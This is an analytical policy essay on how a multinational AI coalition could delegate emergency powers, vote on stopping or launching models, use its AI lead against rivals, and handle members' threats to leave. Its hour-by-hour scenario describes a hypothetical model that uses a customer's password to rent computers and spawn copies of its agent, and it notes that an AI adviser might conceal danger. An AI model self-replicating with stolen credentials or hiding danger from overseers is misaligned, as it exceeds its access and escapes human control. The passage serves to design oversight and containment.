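*Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that lets an agent act for a principal, and that the principal can take back. In a coalition, the member states are the principals and the executive is their agent. By delegating, the members gain speed and the knowledge of people who work with the system daily. CFG proposes this division of work for its European laboratory and cites the European Space Agency, where a council of states oversees strategy and a director general runs operations.

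The risk is what Hawkins and colleagues call agency slack, meaning independent action by an agent against the principal's wishes. An agent can shirk by making too little effort, or it can shift policy towards its own preferences. The coalition's executive might leave a worrying test result unexamined, or treat every profitable release as safe.

States can let an agent choose its methods without losing control of it. The UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but they had little real independence because the US and other Security Council members kept pressing them for specific results. A coalition could likewise let its executive decide how to contain a dangerous model while closely monitoring the executive's actions.

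An agent with nine principals may end up serving one of them. According to NATO, the US president appoints its supreme commander and its council then approves the choice. The commander has also led US forces in Europe since 1952 (Ruiz Palmer and Simón, 2026, *Rebalancing NATO's Command*), so he answers both to the whole alliance and to its strongest member. An AI coalition's executive could favor the US even without a formal tie, because if it needed US votes to confirm its decisions, it would have good reason to make decisions that the US liked.

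The members may also disagree about whether the agent has misbehaved. In 2011 UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, admitted Palestine with the support of Russia and African and Arab states. The US government thought the secretariat had pushed its own policy, and withheld US contributions to UNESCO.

### Controls on the executive

A narrow mandate lists the steps the executive may take, such as suspending access or isolating a computer, instead of telling it to protect the public. Büthe notes in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* that more precise rules leave an agent less freedom. Members should define these powers before they need them. The US government used export controls to cut off Fable 5 in June because, according to Leicht, they were the strongest tool it had at short notice. A power designed for the purpose might not have affected the allies.

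The members agree in advance on triggers for when the executive has to act. CFG gives the example of extra monitoring once a model passes a certain level of ability in synthetic biology. A trigger should oblige the executive to act, not just permit it, because the executive's budget and reputation depend on keeping the system running. That makes the executive more likely to stop a dangerous model too late than to stop a safe one.

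The executive's order expires after a few days unless the members ratify it, so the decision returns to them. Auditors afterwards check what happened, using logs that the executive cannot alter.

Members also need to be able to dismiss the director. Hawkins and colleagues count a party as a principal only if it can revoke the authority it has granted. For an AI project, a treaty clause allowing dismissal may not be enough. If only the director's team has the passwords and knows how to run the system, the members can formally dismiss the team but cannot replace it. A second team with its own access would have to be ready to take over.

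Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, compared sixteen UN institutions and found two combinations of features that went with slack, in which an organisation escapes its members' control. Both included staffing rules that favoured the organisation over its members. The first also had wide access to outside groups, and the second also had broad delegated authority and a vague mandate. An AI executive would probably want freedom to hire, because it would compete with private companies for researchers, and it would work closely with those companies. A narrow mandate would guard against the second combination but not the first.

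Heldt and colleagues inferred slack from members' reactions, such as cutting a budget or setting up a committee to monitor the staff. This method misses slack that nobody punished, and it can count budget cuts that members made for other reasons as evidence of slack.

Ranjit Lall reached a nearly opposite conclusion in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017). Using governments' evaluations of about fifty international organisations and a survey of the organisations' staff, he found that those with more freedom from governments in practice performed better. He argues that states that use an organisation for narrow national purposes do more damage than disobedient officials do. He also argues that formal rules cannot guarantee this freedom, which depends more on how technical the work is and on alliances with groups outside national governments.

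The two studies partly disagree about outside allies. These allies help an organisation resist its members, but the members may punish that resistance as slack even when the organisation is doing its job well. Lall's result is a correlation, which could arise because governments leave successful organisations alone. Still, it is a good reason to keep national governments out of the executive's decisions during the first few hours and to make them judge those decisions afterwards.

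### Silence as consent

NATO can make decisions quickly, without a meeting, through its silence procedure. The secretary general circulates a proposal with a deadline, and the alliance adopts it unless a member objects in time. Members keep their vetoes, but a government that doesn't respond is treated as having agreed.

The silence procedure failed in February 2003, when the US wanted NATO to plan the defence of Turkey in case Iraq attacked it. NATO's *Consultations on measures to protect Turkey* (2003) gives the dates. The council met on Thursday 6 February without agreeing. The proposal would have passed the following Monday if no member had objected, but France, Germany and Belgium did. On 16 February the allies moved the question to the Defence Planning Committee, to which France did not belong. Germany and Belgium dropped their objections, and the committee authorised the measures on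 19 February. The dispute had lasted about a month, according to RFE/RL (2003).

In *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure*, Gallis (2003) explains that the silence procedure works better when only one government has doubts, because that government may not want to be the only one to object in writing. In 1999 Greece was extremely uncomfortable about going to war with Serbia but chose not to object.

This makes silence a poor way to approve the launch of an AI system. A member that has seen a warning sign may keep quiet to avoid being isolated, so the others never learn what it saw. A small government might miss a 24-hour deadline because its only expert is on a plane. Silence is much better suited to prolonging an emergency stop, since a missed deadline would leave a suspect model switched off.

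The move to another committee is also a warning to treaty drafters that if two bodies can take the same decision, the majority will choose the one where the objector has no seat.

### Authority given in advance

In June 2015 NATO let its commander "alert, stage and prepare" troops before governments had decided whether to send them (Stoltenberg 2015, *NATO Speeds Up Military Decision-Making and Approves New Advance Planning*). The commander still needed political approval to deploy them (Stars and Stripes, *Breedlove granted new command powers for new threats*).

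The new powers could save perhaps two days in an unexpected crisis. NATO's fastest force normally needed about five days to respond, or 48 hours when it was already on alert. But an analyst quoted by the Atlantic Council thought the powers would be meaningless unless governments also decided faster. The executive of an AI coalition could use similar authority to test a repair or get an older model ready while the members were still deciding.

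Drones leave even less time to decide than troop movements do. According to European Pravda (2026), NATO countries wanted in June 2026 to give the commander more freedom to shoot drones down, and hoped to agree before a summit in July. Altman (2026) reported in *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense* that by September, after Russian drones and missiles had entered NATO territory, the alliance was changing its air defence plans.

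The air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, over its treatment of the Kosovo Albanians, shows how members can delegate in stages. Before it began, NATO's governments divided the possible targets into three groups:

- The first was clearly military, such as air defences and airfields.
- The second included bridges and fuel depots, which civilians also used.
- The third included police headquarters in cities such as Belgrade.

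Moving from one group to the next needed the council's consent, but attacking a particular target did not, according to Gallis.

Other accounts describe much tighter control. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Assumptions Fall in Kosovo* claims that 19 nations voted on everything, including targets. *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that political leaders and senior commanders at first approved fixed targets one by one. Even at the end, commanders in the field could approve only military targets where they expected little harm to civilians.

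These accounts are easier to reconcile if national governments reviewed targets separately from the council. According to Gallis, the US and British governments raised the most barriers to attacking the second and third groups of targets, although the press mostly blamed France. The US supplied about 70 per cent of the aircraft, so it could hold back an attack even if the council had approved it.

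NATO had expected to bomb for two days, but the campaign lasted 78. Many US officers told GAO that the restrictions had made it longer, more destructive and riskier for the allied forces. The officers may be right, but GAO suggests that the restrictions may also have helped keep the alliance united, and nobody can know whether it would have held together without them.

An AI coalition could copy the three stages. It might let the executive restrict individual accounts freely, withdraw a model once a trigger has occurred, and shut down a whole data centre only with the members' consent.

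### An emergency vote in the euro area

The European Stability Mechanism (ESM), founded in 2012, lends to euro countries in financial trouble. A loan normally needs the agreement of every member that votes. If the European Commission and the European Central Bank both conclude that delay would threaten the euro area's economic and financial sustainability, however, 85 per cent of the votes cast is enough.

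Votes depend on how much capital each country has subscribed. Germany has about 27 per cent, France 20 per cent and Italy 18 per cent, so if everyone votes, any one of them can still block a loan under the emergency rule. The rule speeds up decisions by removing only the vetoes of small members such as Finland, which has less than 2 per cent. In return, the treaty requires the fund to set money aside against losses on emergency loans.

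One good feature is that two other institutions must declare the emergency, so the states that want the loan cannot do it themselves. An AI coalition could similarly ask two independent evaluators to confirm an emergency before a faster voting rule applies.

The ESM made its main loans, to Spain, Cyprus and Greece, under the ordinary rule, so the emergency rule has had no real test. The emergency rule might also save less time than intended, because the German parliament has to approve a new loan before Germany's representative can vote for it, and the ESM's treaty cannot speed up that approval. To avoid this delay, members of an AI coalition would need to authorise their representatives at home before any emergency began.

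The people who vote also affect how quickly a coalition decides. For *Time to React* (2014), Heidi Hardt interviewed about fifty ambassadors at the African Union, the EU, the Organization of American States and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe to learn why some regional organisations respond to crises faster than others. She found that informal relationships among the ambassadors mattered a great deal. Ambassadors who know and trust each other can settle a difficult point in private before a formal meeting.

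Interviews are limited evidence, since ambassadors may overrate their own friendships. Sending a peace operation also takes far longer than switching off a model. Even so, her finding suggests an easy precaution. The same nine deputies should be on call for a year or more and rehearse together, so that they don't first meet during an emergency.

### A dangerous model, hour by hour

Suppose the nine-state coalition sells online access to a model that does office work. An outside evaluator finds that the model sometimes uses a customer's password to rent a computer and start another copy of its agent software there. The copies still send their requests to the project's servers, so the executive can stop them by cutting off access.

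| Time | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The evaluator finds the behaviour | The evaluator tells the executive and all nine governments at once |
| Hour 1 | Staff reproduce it in an isolated test | The executive must block the model's internet access and freeze new releases |
| Hour 4 | Logs show the same behaviour in 40 customers' accounts | The executive replaces the model with the previous version |
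| Hour 12 | A second team of evaluators starts its own tests | The executive must give it the logs and full access |
| Hour 24 | The executive sends its evidence to the members | The council meets |
| Hour 72 | The executive's authority over the stop runs out | The model stays off unless seven of the nine members object |
| Day 60 | The stop ends unless members extend it | Five of the nine must agree to extend it |
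| When ready | Staff offer a repaired model | Six of the nine must approve it as a new release |

The evaluator tells the governments directly because the executive might otherwise play down the discovery. Staff have to reproduce the behaviour before the first trigger applies, which takes an hour but filters out many mistakes. Without that step, one false alarm a month could leave customers with the older model for 36 days a year.

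Going back to the previous version at hour 4 keeps the service running for hospitals and other customers. The executive can do this alone because the members have already approved that version. If that version had the same fault, the executive would have to shut the service down, in stages if the damage allowed it.

At hour 72, keeping the model off requires the consent of three members, the same number needed to extend a member's own halt beyond two weeks. Silence counts as consent, so a government that fails to reply helps to keep the model off. If the rule instead required three explicit votes in favour, a dangerous model could be switched back on because ministers couldn't arrange a meeting.

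Acting alone, the executive may never release a new model, publish weights, restart a model that the members have stopped, or extend its own powers. It also may not attack anyone outside the project. For example, if a copy of a model is running on a rented computer in Brazil, the executive can ask the rental company to close the account, but it cannot break into the machine.

### Stopping and launching

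Members can more safely give an executive emergency power to stop a model than to launch one, mainly because they can lift a stop but cannot recall published weights. Requiring members to ratify the decision afterwards therefore gives them real control over the withdrawal of a model, but not over its publication.

A power to launch is also more tempting to misuse than a power to stop. A director who wanted to help one company or government could release a system that favoured it, and the others would have to deal with the result. A stop usually offers less to gain, but a director could still help a competitor by halting a service just as the competitor launches its own. The 60-day limit should therefore cover repeated stops over the same problem, as with members' own halts.

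The difficult case is an emergency in which a launch would prevent harm. For example, criminals might be using AI to attack hospitals while the project has an unreleased model that could find and fix the security flaws they are exploiting. People could die if the project waited three days for a vote.

The members can prepare for urgent decisions by voting beforehand. Six of the nine could approve that model for defending hospitals in member states, on the project's own computers and for no more than a week. The executive would then decide only whether the conditions applied. This works for emergencies that somebody has foreseen. In other emergencies, the members have to choose between waiting for a vote, which is usually better, and trusting the executive with a power that they may be unable to take back.

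### When AI advises the executive

A director who has an hour to act cannot read the logs of ten million tasks, so an AI system will probably read them and recommend what to do. If the director nearly always agrees, the AI is in effect making the decision, and the members have delegated their power to a system that no treaty mentions.

AI advisers are already good at one part of this work, choosing experiments. The best model that Jaffe and Sherburn tested, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient at this as the best human experts. But models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. In an emergency, an adviser like this might design a good test and then misjudge the result.

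In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5's choices matched those of experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other people and 50 per cent for a coin toss. This is a reason for caution about letting a model settle questions of judgement, although the test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong, and research proposals are not emergencies.

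The executive should at least never rely on advice from the model under suspicion, or from a closely related model that might share its faults. It could use a model from another developer, and the member governments could use their own models. The coalition could also let an AI monitor trigger a temporary stop but never lift or delay one. The monitor could then cause a needless interruption, but it couldn't switch a dangerous model back on. It might still miss or conceal a danger, so human evaluators need their own way to reach the governments.

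Requiring the director to check every recommendation may be less safe than it sounds. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time and the director 85 per cent, a director who overrules it on instinct will make more mistakes. The members can measure how much checking happens by running drills with deliberately wrong advice. If the staff catch only two of twenty planted errors, the members will know that the AI is making the decisions, even if a person signs the orders.

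## Deciding to use the lead against a rival

An executive can stop a dangerous model before ministers meet, but only the member governments should decide to use the coalition's AI lead against another state. They would probably find this harder to agree on than a deployment or a pause. A model that is dangerous to release is dangerous to every member, so better evidence should bring their views closer. But using the lead against a rival can benefit one member and harm another, so members may still disagree when they accept the same facts.

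Suppose the coalition could sabotage a rival's data centre, with a 30 per cent chance that the rival retaliates. The delay to the rival is worth 10 to each member. Retaliation would do 20 of harm to Canada and 60 to South Korea, which is much closer to the rival. Canada then expects to gain 4 and South Korea expects to lose 8. But if South Korea fears the rival's AI more than Canada does and values the delay at 20, it expects to gain 2 and votes yes. A safety test cannot settle how either government should vote, because that depends on how much the government values the delay and how much retaliation would harm its country.

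### Entrapment and abandonment

Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described how every ally has to balance the fear of being dragged into a partner's conflict (entrapment) against the fear of being left alone in its own (abandonment). A government that firmly supports its partner is less likely to be deserted later, but the partner may take more risks because it counts on that support. In July 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, partly for fear of losing its only dependable ally, and a month later it was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

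Firmness towards a rival reassures partners but may provoke the rival, while conciliation makes war less likely but can make partners doubt they will get help.

South Korea might be the first target of Chinese retaliation if it voted for sabotage, and might get slower American help in a crisis if it voted against. Canada could cast either vote at much less risk. Defense Priorities, a think tank critical of US alliance commitments, warns that American protection can turn allies into "reckless drivers". In an AI coalition, the US could just as easily be the reckless one, because its Asian partners are closer to China.

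Voting no may not protect a member from retaliation either. In April 1986 the US bombed Libya from bases in Britain. France and Spain refused to let the aircraft cross their territory, so the US routed them around both countries. Libya then fired two missiles at an American navigation station on the Italian island of Lampedusa, although Italy had taken no part in the raid, and the missiles fell into the sea.

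### From refusing trade to open threats

The table divides the possible uses of the lead into four degrees.

| Degree of use | Example | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing access or trade | Members stop selling AI services and chips to the rival | Trade restrictions in return |
| Defensive cyber operations | Members use the joint project's AI to fix flaws in their networks and shut out intruders | None, unless the defenders enter the rival's computers |
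| Covert disruption | Members secretly corrupt the rival's training run | Similar sabotage, once the rival works out who did it |
| Open coercion | Members threaten to switch off the rival's power grid unless it stops training | Anything up to war |

Ordinary deployment can turn into hostile use without a vote. Suppose the members approve a model for "network security" and a Dutch agency uses it to find a flaw in a common brand of router. If the agency tells the manufacturer, it has defended Dutch hospitals. Under the same approval, an American agency might use the model to find the same flaw, keep it secret, and exploit it to disable computers in a Chinese ministry.

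The treaty should therefore define hostile use by its effect. Any operation that changes or disables a computer outside the member states without its owner's permission could need a vote, whichever agency carries it out. This rule would not cover spying, which most members already do and would not give up. That is a serious gap because an agency that has broken into a network to copy files can often damage the network later.

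### Consensus in NATO

NATO acts by consensus, so any member can keep the alliance out of a war. Article 5 of its treaty treats an armed attack on one ally as an attack on all, but it obliges each of the others to take only "such action as it deems necessary". One ally could send an army and another medical supplies. This wording reduces members' fear of being drawn into a war they don't want, but it also makes it easier for them to abandon an ally under attack.

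The NATO allies have invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They decided by consensus that it applied, but each government decided for itself how to respond. NATO sent surveillance aircraft to patrol American skies, while the US began the war in Afghanistan under its own command, with a few allies it had chosen.

In 2014, NATO members agreed that a cyberattack could also trigger Article 5, and that they would judge each case separately. NATO owns no offensive cyber weapons. Members that have them can offer to use them in a NATO operation without sharing the weapons themselves. An AI coalition would find this arrangement harder to copy, because its members would own the most powerful tool together.

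### Sanctions in the European Union

The EU needs unanimity to impose sanctions, but an abstention doesn't block them. A member can also add a formal declaration to its abstention, which the EU calls constructive abstention. That member doesn't have to apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision binds the EU and must not obstruct it. The decision fails if the members that do this make up at least a third of the member states and at least a third of the EU's population. Austria, Ireland and Malta used constructive abstention in 2022, when the EU began to pay for weapons for Ukraine.

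In September 2026 eleven EU governments, including France and Germany, asked for constructive abstention to be used more and for majority voting to be considered, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*. They also wanted members to stop linking foreign policy to unrelated disputes. EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* (2026) objects that abstaining is no substitute for a government's right to refuse a policy that threatens its vital interests. This objection is strong for an AI coalition, because South Korea would be just as close to China after abstaining. EUalive's *CFSP* (2026) adds that vetoes result from lasting differences between members, which a new voting rule would not remove.

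Later that month the EU's sanctions on about 3,000 people and organisations were due to expire unless all 27 members renewed them. Slovakia insisted on removing two Russian billionaires from the list, and the ambassadors gave themselves another week, according to Euractiv's *Bras de fer contre les oligarques* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026) instead attributes the request to France and Luxembourg. Latvia opposed removing them. But without a renewal the whole list would have lapsed at midnight on 22 September, so Latvia abstained and prepared its own sanctions, according to h.ua's *ЄС продовжив санкції проти Росії на 3 роки* (2026).

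Because the sanctions would lapse by default, the governments that minded a lapse least had an advantage. Still, the EU dropped only two of about 3,000 names to reach agreement and extended the other listings to September 2029, as The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years* (2026) reports. Members will have far fewer chances to bargain with one renewal in three years than they had with a renewal every six months.

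### How the EU got around a veto

The EU had already moved a much larger decision out of this procedure. By the Russian central bank's estimate, Western countries have frozen about $300 billion of Russian state funds. Most of the money is at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium, according to Politis' *Russia's Central Bank Files Second Challenge at EU Court Over Frozen Assets*. Until December 2025, EU members had to renew the freeze unanimously every six months. On 12 December the Council used Article 122, a treaty article for economic emergencies that requires only a qualified majority, to ban transfers of the money back to Russia. *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets* (Cook, 2025) reported that the purpose was to keep Hungary and Slovakia from using their vetoes.

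The freeze can now end only if the Commission proposes lifting it and a qualified majority agrees (Kreilinger 2025, *Article 122 TFEU*). One government could previously have ended the freeze by refusing to renew it, but now even a dozen could not end it by themselves.

The legal argument for the freeze was that returning the money to Russia would damage the EU's economy. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) cites an estimate that growth in 2022–2023 was 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points lower in members bordering the countries at war than in the EU as a whole. Members also faced different risks. Latvia, which borders Russia, has most to fear from a stronger Russian army, while Belgium, which holds the money, has most to fear from lawsuits and retaliation. Belgium voted for the freeze but joined Italy, Bulgaria and Malta in stating that it should not become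 a precedent.

Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the EU's freeze on the Russian central bank's assets is still foreign policy and that passing it by majority broke the EU treaties. The bank sued over the freeze in March 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). It brought a second case in May against a regulation that lets the EU draw on the assets to service a loan to Ukraine.

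On 9 September the EU's General Court dismissed a Hungarian challenge to a 2024 decision to spend profits from the frozen Russian assets on Ukraine's armed forces. The court found that it had no power to review such political and strategic choices, according to Euractiv's *Avoirs russes gelés* (2026). The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether the freeze itself is legal. The Council may have made the freeze easier to challenge in court by calling it an economic measure. The Commission must complete its first annual review by 31 December 2026.

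Kreilinger warns that governments that lose a veto this way may use their remaining vetoes more. For the loan to Ukraine, EU leaders instead exempted Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from the cost. They still needed those countries' consent because the loan required a change to the EU budget, and the Max Planck Society's *Frozen assets* notes that such changes must be unanimous.

In 2003 NATO got around an objection by moving the question to another committee. The EU got around one just by describing the measure differently, and a majority in an AI coalition could likewise call sabotage "enforcement" or "an urgent safety measure". The treaty could prevent this by requiring the stricter voting rule whenever two could apply to an act.

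### Who would judge a breach

Forethought's draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI has no separate rule for hostile acts. The closest items on its list of major decisions are enforcing the project's agreements and deciding whether a non-member is in "good standing". A country in good standing has not attacked a member, by cyberattack or otherwise, and has "verifiably" not tried to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without permission. "Verifiably" puts the burden of proof on the country, so a rival that refuses inspectors could lose its standing even if it has trained no such model.

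A country that loses its standing under the treaty loses both AI-related trade and the promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty. A single vote to punish a rival by banning trade would therefore also remove the treaty's protection against sabotage. Forethought could fix this by adding to its proposal a promise to every country that the coalition will not use the project's AI to attack it first.

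The draft names an expert committee to decide, if necessary, when the project has built AGI, but it names nobody to decide whether a country has broken the rules. The members would vote on that themselves, probably relying on American intelligence. At first the US alone would have enough votes to condemn a rival. If the founders' condition in Forethought's main text also applied, four of the nine founders could block a major decision. But the draft sets no default if five founders think China is in good standing and four don't, so either side might prevail.

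A breach by the US would be even harder to punish, because the US would always have enough votes to block enforcement against itself. The EU deals with this problem by excluding the accused state from votes on suspending its rights. If Forethought's treaty did the same, the other eight founders could at least declare that the US had broken the promise about sovereignty.

An outvoted minority would have few other options, because the draft gives members no right to abstain from enforcement. The Netherlands could vote against sabotaging a Chinese laboratory, and the operation could still run in a data centre in Rotterdam.

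### Four rules and three tests

Suppose the coalition has to decide whether to counterattack after an apparent cyberattack by a rival. As in the earlier examples, each of the nine members is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. In this example, the opt-out rule lets any three willing members use the shared AI while the others stay out.

| Rule | Counterattack after a real first strike | Counterattack after a false alarm | If the strongest member wants to act alone |
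|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 39% | Almost never | Any partner can refuse |
| Supermajority of six | 99% | 0.006% | It needs five partners |
| Opt-out for dissenters | Almost certain | 5.3% | It needs two partners |
| Charter ban on offensive use | Never; members may only defend themselves | Never | No vote can authorise it |

The supermajority looks best on these figures, but it offers little protection if all the members make the same mistake. In February 2018 malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Russian military intelligence had written it and planted clues that pointed to North Korea. If a trick like this fooled all nine governments, only the charter ban would prevent a counterattack on the wrong country.

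A different weakness of the opt-out rule is that it spares a dissenter the cost of an operation but doesn't protect it from retaliation. Under the United Nations' 1974 definition, a state also commits aggression if it lets another state use its territory for an act of aggression. A useful opt-out would therefore let a member keep its own data centres and staff out of the operation. Even then, a rival might not believe that the member had stayed out.

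No voting rule would physically stop the strongest member. In 2003 the US failed to win Security Council support for invading Iraq and invaded anyway, with Britain, Australia and Poland. The banned weapons it cited as its main reason did not exist. Under an opt-out rule, the invasion would have been an official coalition operation, because the US would have needed only two partners. Under the other rules, the US would at least have had to act without the coalition's name and, if the keys and computers were well protected, without its AI.

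A charter ban can also weaken without anyone repealing it. Japan's 1947 constitution renounces war, and its text has never changed. But Japanese governments have read it as allowing armed forces for self-defence, and in 2014 the cabinet decided that these forces could also help an ally under attack in limited circumstances. A coalition would face similar questions, such as whether shutting down an attacker's server abroad counts as defence, and would need somebody other than its strongest member to answer them.

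The ban also has to be hard to amend. Under Forethought's draft, the same two thirds of the votes could repeal a ban and approve an attack the next day. Requiring all nine founders to agree to a repeal would prevent this.

### Whether deadlock invites attack

The main objection to strict rules is that a rival may attack a coalition that it expects to be deadlocked. Suppose the rival would gain 3 from an attack and lose 5 from a counterattack. Attacking is worth it if the chance of a counterattack is below 60 per cent. That chance is 39 per cent under unanimity, so the rival attacks, but 99 per cent under the six-vote rule, so it holds back. A complete ban on counterattacks would be worse than either rule. Under unanimity, the rival could also make a counterattack less likely by threatening the most exposed member, as it could with a halt right.

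This objection is weaker than it seems from the arithmetic, because the members would keep their own armed forces. The US doesn't need permission to defend itself with its own aircraft, just as Article 5 leaves each NATO ally free to respond before the others agree. A deadlock would deny members only the extra capability that the shared AI provides. But if that AI became much more powerful than ordinary weapons, the objection would regain most of its force.

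A coalition that can attack easily may frighten its rival into striking first, especially if the rival expects the lead to grow. Snyder's choice between firmness and conciliation is hard because firmness can provoke a rival and conciliation can embolden it. No rule removes both dangers, but the members can set different rules for starting a conflict and for answering an attack. The charter could ban first use of the project's AI against another state and let six of the nine members approve a counterattack once two independent teams had confirmed who was responsible. In the meantime, the joint project could defend members' networks without a vote. The rival would then have less reason to fear an unprovoked attack, and it could not count on one frightened government to block a response.

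The weak point is that identifying the attacker can take weeks after a cyberattack. South Korea might suffer badly during those weeks and conclude that its partners had abandoned it. The members could reduce that danger by promising immediate help that doesn't depend on knowing the culprit, such as spare computing power, engineers and money for repairs.

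## Threats to leave

A government that its partners have outvoted or abandoned can still leave the coalition. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight when they come from members who could leave. But if leaving is too easy, the members who care most about quality go first and the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty can keep them there long enough to complain.

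Hirschman also noticed that people cannot fully leave some organisations. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people whom the public school educated. Similarly, a state that left an AI coalition because its safety rules were too weak would lose its vote and still face the danger. A state that found the rules too strict could leave and build the AI it wanted, so its threat to leave is more believable. The coalition may therefore loosen the rules to keep that state.

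### What an outside option is worth

A member's outside option is what it could obtain by leaving or never joining. In the standard bargaining model, which John Nash published in 1950, two sides that are alike except in their outside options each get what they would have without a deal, plus half of the remaining gain. If the deal is worth V and the sides would get d₁ and d₂ without it, the first side gets d₁ + (V − d₁ − d₂)/2.

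Suppose a joint project is worth 100 to its nine members, counting money, jobs, access to AI and decisions they like. One member bargains with the other eight, who negotiate as a group.

| Member | What the others get without it | What it gets alone | What it gets from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, while the project needs its chipmaking machines | 40 | 5 | 32.5 |
| Netherlands, after a rival offers to buy the machines | 40 | 15 | 37.5 |
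| Netherlands, once the US can continue alone | 90 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Canada, if it supplies nothing the others lack | 98 | 1 | 1.5 |

Forethought's plan would give the Netherlands about 3 per cent of the votes at the start if the eight smaller founders held equal stakes. In the first row, the Netherlands gets almost a third of the gains because the others lose so much without it. It might take part of this share as a safety rule it wants rather than as money. Once the US can continue alone, the Dutch share of the gains falls by more than three quarters, even though the distribution of votes is unchanged.

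Several essential suppliers cannot all get this much. If Japan, South Korea and Germany were as hard to replace as the Netherlands, each could ask for 32.5, and the four demands would add up to 130. If all four instead negotiated together with the rest of the coalition and everyone split the gain equally, each supplier would get 13.

In a different theory, an outside option matters only if it is better than the deal on offer, because nobody believes a threat to leave for something worse. The Netherlands would then get 50 in the first two rows, and the rival's offer would make no difference. In the third row it would get 10, because the US would refuse anything below 90. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested both theories in a laboratory experiment in 1989, and the second predicted people's deals better. In both theories, the Netherlands loses most of its bargaining power when the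 US no longer needs it.

### How often states leave

The best data come from von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* They searched news reports and archives for exits by 198 countries from 534 organisations, and found 488 since 1914. About 80 per cent were withdrawals and the rest were suspensions. The 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022 average three to four a year, and the rate has not risen recently. About half of the states that left later returned.

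States were more likely to leave if they were dissatisfied, wanted different policies from the other members, or were losing power relative to them. A declining state has reason to bargain now, while a rising one can wait until it is stronger. Neither populism, nationalism nor an organisation's level of authority consistently predicted withdrawal.

By some calculations, states carry out about 10 per cent of their threats to leave. Some threats worked without being carried out. In 2018 the US threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and withdrew the threat before its notice period ended. NATO allies also increased their defence spending faster after President Trump threatened to leave that year, though they had already promised the increase in 2014.

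Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) counted more than 120 threats to leave regional organisations since 1945 and more than 50 exits. These figures make exit look less rare, although some states may have left without threatening to first. The count of threats cannot include those that governments made only in private.

Exit can also influence decisions when nobody threatens it. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans model an organisation in which a powerful group can pass policies at the expense of weaker members. If the weaker members are free to leave, the powerful group pushes its policies only as far as it can without driving them out. Nobody leaves or threatens to, so an exit clause may be working well even if no state has ever used it.

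Withdrawals seldom destroy an organisation, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that the risk rises when a founding member leaves. All the members of a nine-state AI coalition would at first be founders. Most of the organisations in the study own little that a departing member would want to take. One example is the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, which the US said in January 2026 it would leave. Joint technology programmes are more like an AI project, because their members build something valuable together.

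### Leaving a joint programme

In the early 1980s France, West Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK planned to build a fighter jet together. France wanted a lighter aircraft that could land on carriers and use French M88 engines, according to IRSEM's *27 mars 1994 : vol inaugural de l’Eurofighter 2000 Typhoon* (2025). France also demanded a 46 per cent share, EurAsian Times (2026) reports. The others did not accept these terms, and France left in the summer of 1985. It kept its design teams and a demonstrator that the French company Dassault was already building. The demonstrator became the basis of the Rafale. The other four had to share the costs without France and compete with it for exports.

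Germany got much more out of threatening to leave the same programme in 1992. Its defence minister, Volker Rühe, wanted a lighter and cheaper aircraft. Hansard (1992), the record of debates in the British parliament, shows that Britain's defence secretary expected this to waste billions of pounds and delay the aircraft by up to five years. Rühe then told him that Germany would not produce the existing design. The partners agreed to a two-year delay and a lower specification for the German aircraft. Germany stayed and, according to FlightGlobal, agreed to pay DM375 million (about $270 million) for the changes. The partners had more to lose than in 1985, when they had only done studies, because they had since spent billions on development.

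The US left ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, at the end of the 1990s because Congress would no longer pay for it. The US kept what it had learned from the design work and saved several years of contributions. The EU, Japan and Russia lost a major funder and went on with a reactor that cost about half as much. Fear of losing the US probably contributed to the choice of a cheaper reactor, but the other members were also short of money. The US returned to the negotiations in 2003 and agreed to pay about 9 per cent of the construction costs.

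Spain left CERN in 1969 to save money and came back in 1983. It kept its trained physicists but gave up its say in what CERN built. CERN lost a fairly small contribution and still went ahead with its next large accelerator.

Coalition members can threaten to expel another member. The US threatened to remove Turkey from the F-35 programme, but Turkey still bought Russian air defences. When the US removed Turkey, Turkish companies kept the skills they had gained from making parts, but Turkey said it had already paid $1.4 billion. The other members had to replace the Turkish suppliers.

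France also left NATO's military command without leaving the alliance. In 1958 Charles de Gaulle asked the US and Britain to share the direction of Western strategy with France, but they declined. In March 1966 he told President Johnson that France would withdraw from NATO's integrated command and that allied troops and headquarters had to leave the country. France kept its nuclear weapons, its seat on NATO's council and the treaty's promise of help. The allies lost bases and supply routes, and NATO moved its headquarters from Paris to Brussels.

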